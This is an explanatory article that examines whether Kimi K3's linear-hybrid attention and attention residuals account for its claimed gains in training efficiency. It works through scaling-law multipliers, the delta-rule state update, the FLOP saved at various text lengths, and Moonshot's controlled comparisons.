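# Do New Attention and Residual Designs Explain Rapid Gains in AI Capability per Unit of Compute?

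## What is being explained, and how compute efficiency is measured

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a large language model that scored close to the strongest American models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI gave much of the credit to redesigned attention layers and residual connections. These were part of a package of changes that, according to the company, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2. Within a week of the announcement, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, accused the company of training K3 on Fable's outputs, a practice called distillation, as Doina Chiacu reported for Reuters.

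Both stories are possible explanations for how a model can be more capable than expected from the compute used to build it. Sparser use of the model's sub-networks, a better optimiser, better data, more work after the main training run or simply more training compute could each raise the scores too, and any real model combines several of these.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. K3 has 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The layers change the vector using the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training.

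Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. For every token, it computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier token. It then turns the match scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average those tokens' values. In this design, called full attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters.

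Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and this path of addition is the residual connection. The vector that reaches layer 50 is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of the 49 layers below, all at full weight. K3 changes both attention and the residual connection. Most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens, and its Attention Residuals let a layer vary how much it draws from the layers below.

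In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts and sends each token to 16. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but each token passes through only 104 billion of them, called the active parameters. The total count determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Some developers put both figures in the model's name. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a different family from Moonshot's K2, is 375B-A23B, with 375 billion parameters in total and 23 billion active.

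Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. The usual measure of a base model is its held-out loss, the average prediction error on text it did not train on. A loss of 2.0 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 13.5%. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

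### Counting training compute

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it for pre-training with a short formula, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives as:

C ≈ 6·N·D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, because the idle experts do no arithmetic. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

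The 6ND formula leaves out several kinds of computation, some of which matter for K3. It ignores the comparisons between tokens in full attention, which take a small share of the compute for short texts and a large share for long ones, so a new attention layer can save operations that 6ND doesn't count. The formula also covers only the final pre-training run. It excludes trial runs, failed runs, the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning, and any computing that another company did.

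### The rival explanations

A new attention layer or residual path raises capability per unit of compute if a model that has it reaches a lower loss than an otherwise identical model trained on the same data with the same compute. Developers often classify expert sparsity as architecture too, but it works differently, by adding parameters that most tokens don't use. According to jianyuh, the K2 team found that increasing the total number of experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss. K2 has 384 experts, compared with 256 in the similar DeepSeek-V3. This is a real gain per FLOP, but the extra experts take up memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

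The optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The K2 technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), cites earlier Moonshot experiments in which the Muon optimiser substantially outperformed the usual AdamW with the same compute, model size and data. Moonshot sometimes groups the optimiser with architecture. In a July 2026 interview reported by Li Yutong (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied the distillation rumours and attributed K3's performance to original architecture. Among the key technologies, he then named an optimiser that he said makes training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion. Halving D in the 6ND formula halves the compute, so this would be a twofold gain from the optimiser alone. But the optimiser he meant appears to be MuonClip, which K2 already used. If so, it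 cannot explain K3's lead over K2.

Better data also counts as a genuine gain, because models learn more per token from cleaner or better chosen text. The Korean company SKT trained its A.X K2 model on fewer tokens than the roughly 10 trillion used for its predecessor, yet the new model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes this to improved data processing. That is plausible, but comparing two finished models cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of whatever else changed between them. Synthetic text, which developers now use for part of their training, is a grey area because if a stronger model wrote it, the compute used to build that model should be counted too.

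Distillation is a clear case of compute going uncounted. The teacher's developer used compute to produce the teacher's abilities, and the student learns some of them from the teacher's answers. This saves compute for the company doing the distilling, but it is little evidence of how well the student's design uses compute, because the same design would not reach the same capability without a teacher.

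Post-training can also mislead, though less so, because the developer uses its own compute. The K3 technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Such training can raise benchmark scores considerably, and dividing those scores by pre-training compute alone credits the base model with gains that came later. The remaining source of improvement is more compute, which is not a gain in efficiency. By the 6ND formula, K3 uses 104/32, or 3.25, times as much arithmetic per training token as K2. That increase alone would have produced some of K3's improvement over K2.

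### From a fall in loss to a compute multiplier

Researchers compare methods by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The most efficient model of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. They credited the gains to sparsity and residual connections, among other things, which is a precedent for the kind of explanation Moonshot offers.

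For language models the comparison runs through a scaling law, a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of training compute:

L = a·C^(−b)

The constant a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put b at about 0.054. Now suppose that an old and a new method each train a model with compute C, and the new method reaches the lower loss. The compute multiplier m is the factor by which the old method would have to raise its compute to catch up:

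L_old = a·C^(−b)

L_new = a·(m·C)^(−b)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes both a and C and leaves L_old / L_new = m^b, so that

m = (L_old / L_new)^(1/b)

When b is small, the exponent 1/b turns a small fall in loss into a much larger gain in compute efficiency. If b is 0.05, then 1/b is 20, and a 1% fall in loss gives (1/0.99)^20, or about 1.22, so the old method would need about 22% more compute to match it. A 1% fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.98 raises the average probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 13.8%.

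| Fall in loss | Multiplier if b = 0.05 | if b = 0.1 | if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

At b = 0.05, a multiplier of 2.5 corresponds to a loss only about 4.5% lower. Small improvements in loss are therefore worth a lot of money to a developer with a large budget. But an error of only half a per cent in one of the two losses shifts the multiplier by about 10%.

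The multiplier also depends on which curve the researcher fits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law with a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can get below, and treats the law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem. At a loss of 2.0, a curve with a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.2 has the same slope as a floorless curve with b = 0.05. For a 1% fall in loss, the two curves give almost the same multiplier, 1.23 and 1.22. For a 10% fall they give 12.9 and 8.2, so large multipliers that rest on extrapolation deserve less trust.

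The discussion so far assumes that the old and new methods have the same exponent b. In that case m is the same at every scale, and an experiment on small models predicts the gain on a large one. If the new method has a steeper curve, the gain grows with scale. With exponents of 0.055 for the new method and 0.050 for the old, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies m by about 1.26. For this reason, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares designs on their exponents as well as on the constant gap between their curves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that did not change with scale and together came to less than tenfold. The scale-dependent gains it identified came from the move from older LSTM networks to transformers and from a better balance between model size and amount of data.

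A fair comparison also requires training the old method well. Hernandez and Brown noted that their 44-fold figure would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training once the model was practically finished. For the newer models, a minor adjustment that smoothed the decline in learning rate often changed measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, a range that includes the whole gain Moonshot claims for K3.

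### Three efficiencies that are easy to confuse

The multiplier derived above measures loss per training FLOP. Calculating it requires base models, the same held-out text and the same tokenizer, and outsiders rarely have all of these for a commercial model.

Cost per generated token is the cost of running the model after training. It depends on the number of active parameters, the memory that attention uses, the hardware and the seller's pricing. A design can lower this cost without improving the loss, and developers sometimes trade one for the other. SKT, for example, chose the layout of A.X K2 for fast generation over the best use of training compute. Much of K3's redesign is also aimed at lowering running costs. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes many of its new components as more efficient versions of existing ones and singles out Attention Residuals as the exception,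 a change that improves the loss. Moonshot AI credits Kimi Delta Attention, together with caching, for a competitive token price, though Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) placed that price nearer to those of Anthropic's mid-tier models than to Moonshot's earlier discounts. In either case, the price is not evidence of how efficiently the model was trained.

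Most public comparisons are really about benchmark score per training FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, and notes that capabilities may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. Benchmarks can measure either, and different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. On Moonshot's model card, K3 beats Claude Fable 5 by 33.4 to 26.8 on τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, but loses by 43.5 to 53.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, when neither model may use tools. Each model's training compute is the same in both comparisons, so which model looks more efficient depends on the test.

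The press has already conflated these measures. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) described Moonshot's claim as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. If the figure is a compute multiplier, K2's methods would need 2.5 times as much compute as K3's to reach the same loss. A scaling law for loss cannot convert that difference into benchmark points.

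## How linear-style attention works and what computation it saves

A new attention layer can raise a compute multiplier by doing less arithmetic per token or by reaching a lower loss with the same arithmetic. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) clearly does less arithmetic on long texts. Whether this saving could explain a large gain in pre-training depends on the length of the training texts, and K3's published dimensions are enough to estimate the saving.

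### Why full attention gets expensive

An attention layer runs the same computation many times in parallel, each time with different queries, keys and values. Each of these parallel copies is a head. K3 has 96 heads per layer, and in its KDA layers every query, key and value is a vector of 128 numbers. To produce the output o_t for token t, a full-attention head takes three steps:

Score: z_i = q_t·k_i / √d, for every token i up to t

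Weight: a_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Average: o_t = Σ_i a_i v_i

Here d is the length of a key, and the middle step is called the softmax. The thousandth token needs 1,000 scores and the millionth needs a million, so a text of N tokens needs about N²/2 scores per head. That is 34 million for 8,192 tokens and 550 billion for 1,048,576 tokens, K3's maximum. The longer text has 128 times as many tokens but needs about 16,000 times as many scores.

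Standard attention also uses a lot of memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so a model generating text computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It has to keep all of them because a later query may match any earlier key. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer calculates that with 96 heads, storing a separate key and value for each head would take 49,152 bytes per token in every layer. A single conversation of a million tokens would then need nearly 5 terabytes across 93 layers.

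K3's full-attention layers avoid most of this with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek. MLA keeps one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it, which makes the cache about 43 times smaller. But MLA still compares each query with every earlier key, so it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, and its cache still grows with every token.

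### Plain linear attention

Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw match between query and key as the weight, so that o_t = Σ_i (q_t·k_i) v_i. The query then factors out of the sum, and the model can add up everything else as the tokens arrive, without knowing which query will come later:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The term k vᵀ is a table in which row a, column b holds the a-th number of the key times the b-th number of the value. The state S is the running sum of these tables. In K3 it has 128 rows and 128 columns per head, or 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. Softmax rules out this shortcut because its exponential and its division by the total both depend on the current query, so the tables can't be summed in advance. Without softmax, each token takes the same amount of work, and the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

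The weakness of plain linear attention is that it adds new values to S without removing old ones. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so S has two entries. A text gives someone's room number as 10, and the model stores it under the key k = (0.6, 0.8), which makes S = (6, 8). A query equal to k then returns 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10, the correct value. Later the text corrects the room number to 20. Plain linear attention adds 20·k = (12, 16) to S, which becomes (18, 24), so the same query now returns 30 instead of 20.

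### The delta rule

DeltaNet, a linear attention layer that KDA builds on, replaces the old value instead of adding to it. It first reads what the state currently returns for the new key, r_t = S_(t−1)ᵀ k_t. It then writes only the gap between that and the new value, multiplied by a strength β between 0 and 1:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_t − r_t)ᵀ

Rearranging this gives the form in which most papers print it, where I is the identity matrix:

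S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

In the room example, the state returns 10 and the new value is 20, so the gap is 10. With β = 1, the layer adds 10·k = (6, 8), S becomes (12, 16), and the query returns 20. With β = 0.5, the query returns 15, halfway between the old and new values. The model computes β separately for each token, so it can replace most of the old value when the text corrects a fact and change almost nothing when the token is a comma.

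The research firm SemiAnalysis, in its account of Moonshot AI's design, derives this rule as one step of gradient descent with learning rate β. The loss is the squared error between the value S returns for the key and the value it should return. A delta-rule layer therefore learns a little from each text while processing it, separately from the training that set the model's parameters.

### Forgetting by head and by channel

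The delta rule changes only what the state holds along the current key. Content under keys that never come up again stays there and takes up room. Gated DeltaNet deals with this by shrinking the whole state at every token by a factor α between 0 and 1, one number per head:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

KDA uses a separate α for each channel, a channel being one of the 128 numbers in a key and the row of S that goes with it:

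S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Diag(α) multiplies each row of S by its own factor. A row with a factor near 1 can hold its content across a whole document, while a row with a low factor loses most of its content within a few tokens. The factors depend on the token as well as the channel, so the model can clear some rows when the topic changes and keep others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all 128 factors are equal, and that the finer control applies only to forgetting, since one β per head still sets how strongly KDA rewrites S.

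Here is the room example as a full KDA update, starting from S = (6, 8), with k = (0.6, 0.8), v = 20, α = (1, 0.5) and β = 0.5:

1. Forget. The second row halves, and S becomes (6, 4).
2. Read. The state now returns 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 for this key.
3. Compare. The gap is 20 − 6.8 = 13.2, and half of it is 6.6.
4. Write. Adding 6.6·k = (3.96, 5.28) gives S = (9.96, 9.28).

A query equal to k now returns 0.6 × 9.96 + 0.8 × 9.28 = 13.4, halfway between 6.8 and 20. The order matters in KDA because the layer measures the gap against the state after forgetting.

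The repeated shrinking also encodes token order, because an early token's contribution has gone through more updates than a recent token's. K3 relies on this and has no separate position signal, even in its full-attention layers.

Both kinds of layer are widely used. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI use KDA, and that Alibaba's Qwen team is among those that chose Gated DeltaNet. Any advantage from KDA is therefore no longer exclusive to Moonshot.

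### What a fixed-size state loses

A query to a linear attention layer returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query. If two unit-length keys are at an angle θ, reading one also returns cos θ times the other's value, which is half of it at 60 degrees. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so some keys must overlap once a head has stored more than that. Rewriting and forgetting limit the interference, but a state of fixed size can't hold a million tokens' worth of separate facts. Full attention doesn't have this problem because it keeps every earlier key and value in the cache.

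*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a smaller Moonshot model that preceded K3, reports tests of how far KDA's finer forgetting helps. Moonshot trained two-layer networks to reproduce a random sequence backwards, look up the values of several keys, and track 64 stacks of items. The paper reports that KDA was the most accurate of the linear layers as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and that it learned the first two tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2, which forgets but has no delta rule, failed at all three. These results are good evidence that rewriting matters, but weaker evidence about recall over a million tokens, because the longest test sequence was about 500 times shorter.

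Siems and colleagues identify another limit. With the usual ranges for α and β, a KDA update can shrink or overwrite the state but cannot rotate it. Rotation would let a single layer count in cycles, such as the days of the week. They show that KDA gains this ability if α can go as low as −1 and β as high as 2. But when they trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the extended version did about as well as ordinary KDA, so the restriction seems to matter little for ordinary text, at least at that size.

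Developers keep some full-attention layers mainly to preserve recall. K3 repeats a pattern of three KDA layers and one full-attention layer 23 times, then adds a final full-attention layer, for a total of 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. *Kimi Linear* compared several ratios of KDA to full attention in a 16-layer model at equal compute, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Held-out perplexity was 5.66 at one to one, 5.65 at three to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. The difference between the first two is negligible, so the reason to prefer three to one is that it takes less computation to run. Higher ratios raised the loss, by about 0.5% at seven to one.

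Other developers have settled on similar proportions. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the median share of full-attention layers is one quarter among the seven 2026 models in its census, including K3. Developers read one another's papers and may have copied a ratio that worked, so the similarity doesn't show that one quarter is the best share.

### Training in chunks, and why K3 limits forgetting

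In the KDA formula, S_t depends on S_(t−1), so a program that followed it literally would need a million consecutive steps for a million-token text, each multiplying a matrix by a vector. This suits GPUs badly because their fastest units, the Tensor Cores, only multiply matrices by matrices. On Nvidia's H100 chip, according to codepointer, the Tensor Cores perform about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, while the general-purpose cores perform roughly 67 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic.

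The solution is to process the text in chunks, of 16 tokens in K3's case. Let u_t = β_t (v_t − r_t) be the correction that token t writes into the state. Within a chunk, each correction depends on the state at the start of the chunk and on the corrections of the tokens before it. Together they form a small system of linear equations:

(I + L)·U = B

The rows of U are the 16 corrections. B holds the values these corrections would have if no other token in the chunk had written anything, and L holds the overlaps between each token's key and the earlier keys, adjusted for forgetting and for β. L's nonzero entries all lie below the diagonal because no token depends on a later one, so solving the system takes little computation. A few matrix multiplications then yield all 16 outputs and the state for the next chunk. The results match those of the token-by-token formula, apart from rounding, but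 a million tokens take 62,500 consecutive steps instead of a million.

L is the difficult part to compute. Each entry depends on the amount of forgetting between two tokens in every channel. To get all the entries in one matrix multiplication, the program multiplies each later key by the forgetting accumulated since the start of the chunk and divides each earlier key by its own accumulated forgetting. If a channel keeps only 0.1% of its content at each token, the divisor after 16 tokens is 10⁻⁴⁸, and dividing by it gives a number far above 3 × 10³⁸, the largest that the 16-bit format can represent. The forgetting rate in *Kimi Linear* had no limit, so its software had to do part of this work pair by pair, without the Tensor Cores.

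Moonshot AI removed the problem in K3 by keeping every α above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Over 16 tokens, the reciprocal of the accumulated forgetting then stays below e⁸⁰, roughly 6 × 10³⁴, which fits. One token can no longer wipe a channel completely, but it can still remove 99.3% of the content, and two in a row can remove more than 99.99%. The lower limit on α speeds up training by getting more operations per second out of the same chips, which does not change the count of training FLOP.

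### The arithmetic saved

The dimensions Moonshot AI has published for K3 are enough to estimate how much arithmetic the hybrid layout saves compared with full attention in all 93 layers. A forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, takes two operations per token for each of the 104 billion active parameters, or 208 billion FLOP per token, not counting attention's comparisons between tokens.

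For each earlier token, a full-attention head spends about 2 × 128 operations on the score and another 2 × 128 on adding the value to the average. In a text of T tokens, the average token has about T/2 tokens before it. Full attention in all 93 layers would therefore take:

Attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × 128 × 96 × 93 × T/2 ≈ 2.3 million × T

At 8,192 tokens this is 18.7 billion FLOP, or 8% of the forward pass. At 1,048,576 tokens it is 2.4 trillion, or 92%.

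KDA itself takes little compute. For a chunk of C tokens and a head of width D, SemiAnalysis counts 12C³ + 8C²D + 6CD² operations. With C = 16 and D = 128, this is about 118,000 operations per token and head, or 0.8 billion FLOP per token across K3's 69 KDA layers, regardless of text length. A KDA head uses fewer operations than a full-attention head once a token has more than about 230 tokens before it.

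| Text length in tokens | Attention FLOP per token, all 93 layers full | Share of forward pass | Forward-pass FLOP saved by K3's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 19 billion | 8% | 6% |
| 32,768 | 75 billion | 26% | 19% |
| 131,072 | 300 billion | 59% | 44% |
| 1,048,576 | 2.4 trillion | 92% | 68% |

The table's figures are approximate. K3's full-attention layers use keys of 192 numbers, not the 128 assumed in the table, and correcting this raises the attention share at 8,192 tokens to about 10% and the saving to about 7%. A version of K3 with full attention throughout would also have a slightly different number of active parameters. The calculation ignores the softmax and assumes that each text fills the whole context. Shorter documents packed together would need fewer comparisons if the software kept them separate, so the saving would be smaller. The rest of training takes roughly twice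 as much arithmetic as the forward pass for both kinds of computation, so the percentages hold approximately for training as a whole.

A 6% saving corresponds to a compute multiplier of only 1.06. If a hybrid model of K3's shape shows a large gain in pre-training on texts of about 8,000 tokens, nearly all of that gain must come from reaching a lower loss for the same compute, or from something other than attention. A multiplier based on the 6ND formula would not include even the 6% saving.

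The small models that developers use to test new designs are a partial exception, because attention takes a larger share of their compute. The smallest model in the scaling experiments of *Kimi Linear* has 653 million active parameters, 16 layers and 16 heads, and was trained on 4,096-token texts. By the same calculation, full attention would take about 17% of its forward-pass compute, and the hybrid layout would save about 11%. Part of a gain at that scale could come from this saving, which would be a smaller share of compute in a larger model with the same text length.

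The hybrid layout saves more compute on long texts. Moonshot lengthened K3's training texts from 8,000 tokens to a million over four stages of pre-training, and the overall saving depends on how many tokens it used in the later stages. If 1% of the tokens came in million-token texts and the rest in texts of 8,192, the hybrid layout would cut total compute by a factor of 1.14. If 10% did, the factor would be 1.7. Both shares are illustrative, but they show that even a modest amount of long-text training would make the saving important. Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks would benefit in the same way.

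At a million tokens, the 24 remaining full-attention layers account for about three quarters of K3's forward-pass FLOP. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, the company replaced these layers with a sparse form of attention and kept all 69 KDA layers, as Raschka describes. A small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the layer compares the query only with those. The other tokens remain available for later queries.

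### Memory and decoding speed

The memory savings are easier to see because they follow almost directly from the number of layers replaced. Zhang and colleagues report up to 75% less KV cache for Kimi Linear, which also has three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. For K3, codepointer calculates that the 24 full-attention layers add 27 KiB to the cache per token, compared with 105 KiB if all 93 layers used MLA. Over a million tokens, that is about 29 gigabytes instead of 112, or 74% less.

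For short texts, K3's hybrid design uses more memory than an all-MLA version would, because the KDA layers need memory for their full state from the first token. That state takes about 222 MiB per request if stored in 16-bit numbers. By codepointer's calculation, the hybrid uses more memory until the text reaches about 2,900 tokens. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers for accuracy roughly doubles that threshold.

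Using less memory also speeds up generation. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read the parameters and the whole cache from memory. By SemiAnalysis' count, a KDA head does about 7D² operations per generated token and moves about 8D² bytes, which is less than one operation per byte. GPUs can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to move a byte, so memory traffic, not arithmetic, limits the speed. At a million tokens, Zhang and colleagues measured up to 6 times the decoding throughput of full attention for Kimi Linear, and Moonshot claims up to 6.3 times faster decoding for KDA at that length.

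A cache one quarter of the size would by itself suggest a gain of at most about four times. *Kimi Linear* attributes the sixfold gain to batching. Smaller caches let a GPU process more requests at once, and each read of the parameters serves all of them. The sixfold gain therefore applies to a busy server handling very long texts. At 4,000 tokens, the paper found Kimi Linear about as fast as full attention.

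Commercial services also lose part of the memory saving because they have to store extra copies of KDA's state. When a user sends a follow-up message, the server reuses the stored results for the conversation so far. A KV cache has a separate entry for every token, so the server can continue from any point, but KDA overwrites its state at each token, so the server can continue only from a point where it saved a copy. SemiAnalysis notes that saving a copy at every token would defeat the purpose of linear attention, and that the serving software vLLM instead saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Each copy of K3's state takes between 230 and 450 megabytes, depending on precision, while the full-attention layers add about 900 megabytes of cache over the same 32,000 tokens. Including the copies saved every 32,000 tokens reduces the saving over an all-MLA model from 74% to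 between 61% and 68%.

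## What controlled experiments say about linear and hybrid attention

On texts of about 8,000 tokens, K3's hybrid layout saves only about 7% of the arithmetic, so any large gain in pre-training has to come from a lower loss at the same compute. Developers measure this by training models that differ only in their attention layers. Moonshot published such a comparison in October 2025, nine months before it announced K3, and other groups have run similar ones. In most of them, hybrids do at least as well as full attention, but the gains in training efficiency are much smaller than the 2.5-fold gain Moonshot claims for K3.

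### Moonshot's own comparison

For the main experiment in *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot trained three mixture-of-experts models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The first, the full-attention baseline, used MLA in every layer. The second, GDN-H, was a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet for its linear layers. The third, Kimi Linear, had three KDA layers for each MLA layer.

All three trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, sampled from Kimi K2's pre-training data, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They then went through the same long-context phase and fine-tuning. Each run took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than 1% of K2's pre-training compute.

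| Test | Full attention (MLA) | GDN-H | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, mean of 14 tests | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Base model, MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, mean of 12 tests | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuned model, MMLU-Pro | 65.7 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Texts of 128,000 tokens, mean of 8 tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |
| Texts of 128,000 tokens, RULER (finding and combining facts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |

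Kimi Linear had the best average at every stage, but its lead over full attention shrank from 1.6 points to 1.1 after fine-tuning, and on MMLU-Pro from 3.8 points to 1.7. The paper's abstract overstates the results by claiming a sizeable margin on all tasks. The two base models tied on the MATH benchmark. After fine-tuning, Kimi Linear scored below full attention on LiveBench and the coding test EvalPlus, and also on three of the eight long-text tests. Some of its leads are tiny. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it led by 0.7 points, or about a fifth of a problem.

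The long-text advantage also depended on removing the position signal from the full-attention layers and using only KDA to encode token order. Moonshot trained a second version of Kimi Linear with the same KDA layers but with rotary position encoding (RoPE), the usual way of marking token order, in the full-attention layers. It averaged only 51.8 on the long-text tests, slightly below full attention.

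Moonshot then trained the full-attention model and Kimi Linear on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm and settings for both. The two started at similar accuracy on the training problems, but Kimi Linear improved faster, both on those problems and on two test sets, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. A similar advantage could matter a good deal for K3, which went through extensive reinforcement learning. But the experiment covered only mathematics, and the paper gives accuracy curves, not a compute multiplier.

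### A multiplier of about 1.16

The paper's compute multiplier comes from a separate set of smaller models. Moonshot trained five sizes with full attention, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, on 39 to 128 billion tokens, and five matching hybrids. A Chinese translation of the paper, *Kimi 线性* (2025), gives the two fitted curves as:

L_MLA = 2.3092·C^(−0.0536)

L_Kimi Linear = 2.2879·C^(−0.0527)

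C is in petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The paper reports a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.16× for the hybrid, which corresponds to a loss only about 0.8% lower.

Because the two exponents differ, the multiplier is not the same at every scale. Setting the hybrid's loss at compute C equal to the full-attention loss at compute m·C gives:

m = (2.3092 / 2.2879)^(1/0.0536) · C^(0.0527/0.0536 − 1) ≈ 1.19·C^(−0.017)

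| Training run | Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Multiplier from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the fit | 1.8 | 1.18 |
| Largest model in the fit | 15 | 1.14 |
| The 1.4-trillion-token comparison | 290 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2's pre-training | 34,000 | 1.00 |

The slopes of the two curves are too close to support the last row, which extrapolates more than 2,000-fold beyond the data. The fits therefore don't establish that the advantage vanishes at about the compute of K2, where the curves meet. If the largest hybrid's loss had been about 0.3% lower, the exponents would have been equal and the multiplier would not have declined. The fits do count against the advantage growing with scale, because the full-attention curve is, if anything, steeper.

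The setup favoured full attention in one respect, because Moonshot tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate for each full-attention model and then used the same settings for the hybrids. Moonshot expects the hybrids to do better if tuned separately.

The setup also favoured the hybrid because Moonshot had already chosen the hybrid's layer ratio and other details through ablations at the smallest size. In those ablations, the final design reached a validation perplexity of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for full attention. KDA includes a short convolution, which blends each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it. Without the convolution, perplexity rose to 5.70, so it accounts for about 40% of the gap. The ablations don't include a full-attention model with the same convolution, which might have narrowed the gap.

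The multiplier probably leaves out the arithmetic that KDA saves. Each hybrid trained with the same configuration as its full-attention counterpart, and the training losses of the smallest pair, 2.246 and 2.222, lie close to the fitted curves if C is simply 6ND, which doesn't count that arithmetic. Those two losses alone give a multiplier of 1.22, compared with 1.18 from the curves at that size. The difference gives some idea of the uncertainty in the estimate.

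### Loss in other groups' experiments

inclusionAI's Ling Team also found an advantage for hybrids. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, fitted curves of training loss against compute for full attention and for hybrids with Lightning Attention. This is a simpler linear layer than KDA. It forgets at a fixed rate in each head and has no delta rule. The hybrids had lower loss throughout, and a ratio of seven linear layers to one full-attention layer did well at the larger compute budgets. The team used that ratio in its 104-billion-parameter model, Ring-flash-linear-2.0. The paper doesn't state a compute multiplier.

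That ratio differs from Moonshot's choice of three to one, but the two results are compatible on training loss, the measure that Han and colleagues used. In Moonshot's ablation, hybrids at three to one and seven to one had the same training perplexity, 9.23. The seven-to-one hybrid did worse only on the validation text that Moonshot relied on, which it had deliberately drawn from a different distribution.

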